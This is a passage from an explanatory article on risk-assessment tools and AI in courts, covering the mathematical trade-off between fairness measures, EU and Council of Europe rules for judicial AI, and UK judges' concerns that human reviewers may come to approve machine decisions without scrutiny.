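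In both groups, 60% of flagged people are arrested again, and the tool fails to flag the same share of people who are arrested again. Yet someone who would not be arrested again is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To equalize that rate, the tool could wrongly flag 32 people in group B instead of 8. But then only 12 of the 44 people flagged in group B, or 27%, would be arrested again, compared with 60% in group A.

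The general relationship is:

```
wrongly flagged  =  p/(1 − p)  ×  (1 − V)/V  ×  (1 − M)
```

Here p is the share of the group arrested again, V is the predictive value, and M is the share of those arrested again whom the tool missed. If V and M are the same for two groups but p differs, the share wrongly flagged must differ too. The exceptions are trivial or unrealistic, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved results like this in 2016.

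The conflict remains even though the formula is published. APPR reports that the PSA predicts well across racial and ethnic groups, but where arrest rates differ, one group may still bear more of the mistakes. A judge has good reason to want a score to mean the same for everyone, while a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Somebody has to choose between these aims, and the choice is harder to defend if one group has more arrests partly because police watch it more closely.

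### Rules for AI in court

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Their makers must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Under the Act's preamble, software that only carries out rules written entirely by people does not count as AI, so a court program built from hand-written rules might be exempt from requirements that apply to one trained on data.

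The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, has had a non-binding ethical charter for AI in courts since 2018. Under its principle of user control, judges should be able to review the data behind a result and remain free to depart from that result. The judiciary of England and Wales took a similar position in October 2026. It will allow AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

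Some senior UK judges expect the limits on AI decisions in court to change. At a conference on AI and the legal profession, Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested low-value civil disputes as a possible area for experiments with automated decisions (Hilborne, *Sales*, 2026). The parties might agree to a decision by AI, or an AI might decide first, subject to review by a human court. He considered serious criminal cases "plainly a very different matter". Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, had said in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026) that courts may be unable to impose machine-made judgments on people who have not consented.

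### When the judge stops checking

All these rules rely on a human who is willing and able to disagree with the machine. Vos doubted that this would last. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) reports his prediction that a judge who receives 1,000 machine-made decisions will approve them under pressure of time and money. According to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*, Sales said that the more reliable a machine seems, the more readily people accept its answers, until the human approves them without scrutiny.

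The judges in Dane County used their own judgment, rejecting about a quarter of the recommendations they saw. But they handled cases one at a time, had other evidence, and used a tool that predicted poorly. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence of how independent a judge would be with a long queue and software that is nearly always right.

Sales also worried that judges could lose the ability to check a machine's work. If machines do the research, analysis and writing, judges will get less practice at all three, so he suggested training some lawyers and judges without AI. Courts could measure how much judges defer to the software, as Dane County did, by withholding its output in a random share of cases and comparing the decisions. If judges almost always agree with the output when they see it but often decide differently when they don't, the software is in effect making the decisions.
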